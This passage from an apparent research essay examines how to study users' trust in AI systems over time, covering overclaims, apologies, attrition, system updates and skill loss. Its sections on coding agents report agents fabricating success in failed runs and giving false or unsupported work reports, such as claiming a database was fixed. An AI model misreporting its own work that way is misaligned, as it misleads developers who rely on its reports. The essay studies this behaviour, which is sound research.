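Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code, both on changes with traceable AI use and on those without. According to the study, this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention. Longer changes could also explain some of the decline. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer who kept writing two comments on each pull request would have left fewer comments per line.

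*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. This is a snapshot, so it can't show whether people had started out more careful. The person who submitted the code may also have checked it thoroughly, which a record of other people's reviews would not show.

### When an agent admits a failure or reports a false success

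Developers often read an agent's account of its work before they read the code, or instead of it. An overclaim, such as a report that a test passed when the agent never ran it, may therefore mislead them for a long time. The studies by Anthropic and by He and colleagues do not separate overclaims from admitted failures, so their figures can't show how either affects developers' trust or checking.

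In Anthropic's logs, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses could help people decide when to pay attention, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent that asks a good question at the start of a job can also still misreport the result at the end.

Researchers studying the effect of an overclaim would need to verify a sample of the agent's reports themselves and follow the same developers for some weeks before and after each one discovered a false report. After being misled about a test, a developer might open the test logs every time but keep accepting routine documentation edits. Her overall checking rate would barely rise, even though she had learned which of the agent's claims to doubt.

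## Why short and long studies can give different answers

A short study can end before users discover an error. For example, a developer may accept a coding agent's false report and find the fault three weeks later, after she has given her ratings. A short study can also miss when apologies stop restoring trust. In a long study, the least satisfied users may drop out, or the software may be updated partway through. Each problem has a remedy, but the remedies cost money, and some require researchers to plant errors in people's work.

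### Errors that users discover late

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks. If it admits every failure, the user sees all 20 by the end of the session. If it reports them as successes, she finds 2 during the session and 12 in total within a month.

| Invented example | Agent admits failures | Agent overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Rate the user sees at the end of the session | 80% | 98% |
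| Rate the user sees after a month | 80% | 88% |

A rating at the end of the session therefore favors the agent that overclaims. Waiting a month narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because 8 failures are still hidden. The honest agent can be trusted more only if a discovered overclaim reduces trust more than an admitted failure does. If the reductions add up, a discovered overclaim would have to reduce trust more than 10 times as much as an admitted failure at the end of the session (20 ÷ 2), but only about 1.7 times as much after a month (20 ÷ 12). The second figure is plausible, because a false report can make the agent seem dishonest as well as less able.

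Real agents overclaim only some of their failures. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), command-line coding agents fabricated success in 26 per cent of failed runs, typically once they could no longer rescue the task. Milder false claims are also common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real development work with the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent). The researchers also counted errors such as a wrong number of files, so not all of these claims hide a failed task.

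They also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the fault. In one, the agent said it had fixed a database, but the same errors appeared as soon as the user restarted the server. In another, the agent's tests passed and it said all tasks were complete, but its code skipped a step for tables with one kind of key. A user without such a table might not notice for months. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 per cent in other sessions. These figures cover only overclaims that someone caught, so they don't measure how satisfied people are while an overclaim stays hidden.

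An experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a rating can change once people learn the outcome. Two hundred people shopped for a product with a required feature, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on ratings that a simulated customer, played by a language model, gave before knowing the outcome, and half used one trained on ratings given afterwards. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

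| Ratings used in training | First rating, 1 to 5 | Second rating, 1 to 5 | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ between the two models. The purchases were imaginary and participants learned the outcome in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to a fault they discover weeks later. But it supports asking users to rate the system again once they know what it did.

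People who recognise an error may still not prefer honesty. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans each saw 18 AI answers in a session of about 17 minutes. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal. A group that saw nine wrong answers and no refusals was slightly more satisfied overall than one that saw eight wrong answers and two refusals with reasons (3.38 against 3.21 out of 5, p = .049). Nobody had to act on the answers, so the wrong ones had no consequences for them. Users are probably also less satisfied at first with an agent that admits a failure, before they have had to repair anything.

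### Repair effects that fade

A regression model can describe how the benefit of a repair message changes over later sessions:

Trust = b0 + b1 × R + b2 × s + b3 × R × s

R is 1 for users who received the message and 0 for those who did not, and s is the number of sessions since then. The term b2 captures any change in trust that would have happened without the message. Subtracting one group's trust from the other's leaves the benefit of the message:

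Benefit after s sessions = b1 + b3 × s

With invented values of b1 = 0.5 and b3 = −0.1, an apology raises trust by 0.5 points at first, by 0.2 points after three sessions and by nothing after five. A researcher who collects only one immediate rating can estimate only b1, and would report a benefit of 0.5 points. For a promise that the machine later keeps, the invented values might be b1 = 0.1 and b3 = 0.05. The promise raises trust less than the apology at first, but after five sessions it raises trust by 0.35 points, while the apology no longer has any effect.

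Two measurements are enough to estimate b3 but not to test whether the change follows a straight line. The equation for the apology gives a benefit of −0.5 after ten sessions, but the actual benefit might well level off near zero. Researchers need at least three widely spaced measurements to test this, for the same reason that a few ratings after an error can't distinguish full from partial recovery.

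In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot's apology with a sad face recovered 44 per cent of the lost trust in one task and 38 per cent in another. Both figures come from the same session, and the study had no comparison without the apology, so they correspond to b1 at best.

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence on fading. It reports an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose trips had taken longer than the app estimated. Those who got no apology spent 5 to 10 per cent less than comparable customers who hadn't had a late trip. The researchers randomly varied whether customers got an apology by email, what kind it was and whether it came with a five-dollar coupon, then tracked their spending for three months.

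Any benefit from an apology alone faded quickly. An apology with a coupon still had a detectable benefit after three months, even with the cost of the coupon subtracted. Coupons encourage spending by themselves, but one sent after a late trip increased spending more than one sent at a random time. After several late trips, repeated apologies could do more harm than fewer apologies, particularly if they had promised improvement. These results measure spending rather than trust, but they show that an effect visible at first can disappear within three months.

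Apologies also worked much better on people with little experience of Uber than on those who knew it well. Participants in a typical single-session experiment have never used the machine, so these experiments may test trust repair where it works best. The result fits poorly with de Visser's goodwill theory. The model Halperin and colleagues use explains it much as Guo and Yang's running totals would, since one apology email adds little to a belief already based on a hundred rides.

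### Users who leave

A long study can avoid these problems and still mislead if people drop out. In an invented example, 100 users start with a mean trust of 5.0 out of 7. After an error, 40 users fall to a mean of 3.0 and leave, while the other 60 stay in the study with a mean of 5.5. Trust appears to have risen by half a point if only the remaining users are counted, but the mean of all 100 has fallen by half a point, to 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 4.5.

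If the 60 were at 5.5 all along, nobody's trust rose. The 40 who left must have started at 4.25, and their departure lifted the average. Comparing the remaining users' ratings with their own earlier ones would correctly show no change, but it would still miss the fall in trust among those who left.

Attrition can even make a helpful repair look harmful. Suppose that, without an apology, 60 of 100 users would stay with an average trust rating of 5.5, and 40 would leave with an average of 3.0. An apology persuades 20 of those 40 to stay and raises their average to 3.5. The average among remaining users is then 5.0 instead of 5.5, even though the average across all 100 has risen from 4.5 to 4.6. Something similar may have happened among the gig drivers whom Chen and colleagues studied, because the two versions of the tool that kept the most drivers also had the lowest daily trust ratings.

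Researchers can address this by contacting the people who quit and asking them the same question. If none of the 40 reply, their mean could be anywhere from 1 to 7, so the mean of all 100 could be anywhere from 3.7 to 6.1. A few replies would narrow that range, although the angriest people may be the least willing to answer. Records of behaviour have an advantage here because a customer who never takes another Uber ride still has a spending figure of zero.

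### Users and systems that change

Even if no one drops out of a long study, a trend in trust can have several causes, such as novelty wearing off, users learning, and the company updating the system. Suppose trust falls from 5.5 in a user's first week to 5.3 in the ninth. Very little may have changed, or a better model may have offset most of a large drop in trust as the novelty wore off.

Staggered start dates can separate the effect of a system update from the effect of the user's experience. In an invented example, half the users start in January and half in March, and the company updates the system in February.

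| | January, old version | March, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 5.5 (week 1) | 5.3 (week 9) |
| Started in March | not yet using it | 5.9 (week 1) |

Among new users, the new version scores 0.4 points higher than the old one. In March, when everyone has the same version, people with eight weeks' experience score 0.6 points lower than newcomers. The overall fall of 0.2 therefore combines a rise of 0.4 from the update with a fall of 0.6 from experience. This calculation assumes that the two groups are alike, so researchers should assign start dates at random. It also assumes that the update affects experienced users and newcomers equally, which may be wrong, since updates disturbed the experienced planners in Kahr's interviews.

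Start dates can't separate fading novelty from learning, because both depend on how long someone has used the system. Seeded errors, which are outputs that researchers know are wrong and place among ones they know are right, can help. A user who is learning should reject more of the wrong outputs while still accepting the right ones. A user who has only lost interest may like the system less or open it less often, but should not get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

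A very large log doesn't solve the problem by itself. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became rarer relative to the number of messages that developers sent. The agents may have improved, but the researchers could count only problems that developers objected to in the conversation, so the rate would also fall if developers checked less or quietly fixed the code themselves. Inaccurate reports by the agent grew as a share of all problems, but they didn't necessarily become more frequent, because problems overall became rarer.

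Tang and colleagues acknowledge that improving models and a changing mix of tools may have contributed to these trends. They could not compare models properly because 14,789 of the sessions came from a tool whose exports don't record which model was running. System versions are easy to log during a study but almost impossible to reconstruct later.

### A study that could separate the causes

One study could combine these remedies. For example, bookkeepers could use an invoice assistant for six months while researchers make the following comparisons.

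| What the researchers do | What they can then compare |
|---|---|
| Plant a serious error in week 2 or week 12, at random | Early and late errors |
| Have the assistant admit the error or report success, at random | Admitted failures and overclaims, including when users discover them |
| Follow a discovered error with an apology or nothing, at random | Trust with and without the repair |
| Seed invoices with known amounts throughout | Right and wrong entries that users accept in month 1 and month 6 |
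| Ask about trust immediately, then after a week, a month and three months | Immediate and lasting effects |
| Put the same questions to people who quit | Everyone who started and those who remain |
| Assign start dates at random and log every version | Effects of updates and of experience |

Random timing matters because natural errors cluster. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, a session had a problem 52 per cent of the time if the previous session on the same project had one, and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. If a researcher compared developers who had just met an error with those who had not, any difference might be due to how hard their projects were.

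Such a study would be expensive. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

People per group = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the expected difference in standard deviations, and the formula gives the group size needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The average effect of trust repair is small, and if d is 0.2, each group needs 400 people. Measuring the effect of an apology separately after early and late errors takes four groups, or 1,600 people. If 30 per cent can't be reached by the end, the researchers must recruit about 2,300. At a hypothetical payment of 100 euros each, participants would cost 230,000 euros, excluding staff costs. Adding the comparison between admitted failures and overclaims would increase the cost further.

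The formula also shows why fading is hard to prove. When a benefit shrinks by half, researchers need four times as many people to detect it. A study that finds a significant benefit on the first day but not after three months may have been too small to detect what was left. Researchers should report the range of effects that fit the data at each point, not just whether each result was significant.

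A large company can easily find enough users, but it has a stake in the results. Three of the four researchers in the Uber experiment worked for the company at the time, and under their contract, nobody reviewed the paper before it was published. Outside researchers would be wise to ask for the same terms.

Planting errors in real work is hard to justify because a wrong payment, for example, can hurt a supplier who never agreed to take part. Chen and colleagues say most experiments have low stakes for ethical and practical reasons. Nahar and colleagues included false answers on subjects such as health and law but debriefed everyone at the end of a short session. In a six-month study, someone could act on a false answer long before the debriefing.

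Researchers could hold back the payment on every invoice with a planted error, so that no error leaves the office. But if they corrected the bookkeeper immediately, she would get feedback that ordinary users lack and might learn faster than they do. Researchers could instead fix the payment without telling her and reveal the error on a randomly chosen later date. Participants should also agree in advance to occasional planted errors. That warning may make them more watchful, so the study would probably overstate how much people normally check, but comparisons between groups given the same warning would still be fair.

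A gentler design uses errors that happen anyway and randomises only the response to them. Uber, for example, didn't delay any trips for its experiment. Researchers who study coding agents may not need to plant overclaims either, since more than a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled already contained a false or unsupported claim. Their automatic detector caught 87 per cent of such claims, and human annotators confirmed 91 per cent of the claims it flagged. But a researcher who spots a serious overclaim ought to tell the developer at once, which ends the delay that the study was supposed to observe. Waiting is acceptable only when the error can do little harm, so this design would reveal least about serious errors.

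### Skills that reliance data can miss

If it measured only trust and reliance, even the combined study would not show whether people can still reason without AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that long-term studies such as Kahr's examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they keep this ability.

Reliance can stay appropriate while skill declines, and a measure of appropriate reliance would not detect the decline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant misreads 20 of 80 photographed invoices. In January the bookkeeper would misread only 4, so she is right to enter them all by hand. By December she is out of practice and would misread 24, so she is now right to accept the assistant's figures. She makes the better choice both times, but the errors in her ledger rise from 4 to 20.

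*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted performance overestimated how well they would do alone. The study randomly varied the cost of asking, but participants chose whether to ask, so people who were already struggling may have asked more. After statistical adjustment for initial ability, more independent effort was still associated with larger gains in skill. This is evidence that people learned less, which is not quite the same as losing a skill they already had.

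*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that performance improved with AI and dropped sharply after its removal, and that people gave up more easily. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news better with an AI's help but became worse at spotting fake items on their own. Their ability to recognise real items held steady, so a general loss of interest can't easily explain the decline.

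Skill loss doesn't seem inevitable. *Open Questions* describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of chess players who used AI feedback over time. Some players improved and others stagnated, depending on how they used the feedback. Cognitive forcing might also help, but its effect may wear off as users get used to the prompts. People who reflect only when the software prompts them may also lose the habit of reflecting on their own.

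Researchers can test for skill loss by having participants do some of the work without the assistant at the start, in the middle and at the end of the study. They also need a comparison group that never has the assistant, because skills change for other reasons. The bookkeeper, for example, could enter 20 photographed invoices by hand each month, and researchers could check her entries against the suppliers' originals. Her trust ratings can't replace this test, because they may rise if she gets worse at spotting the assistant's mistakes.
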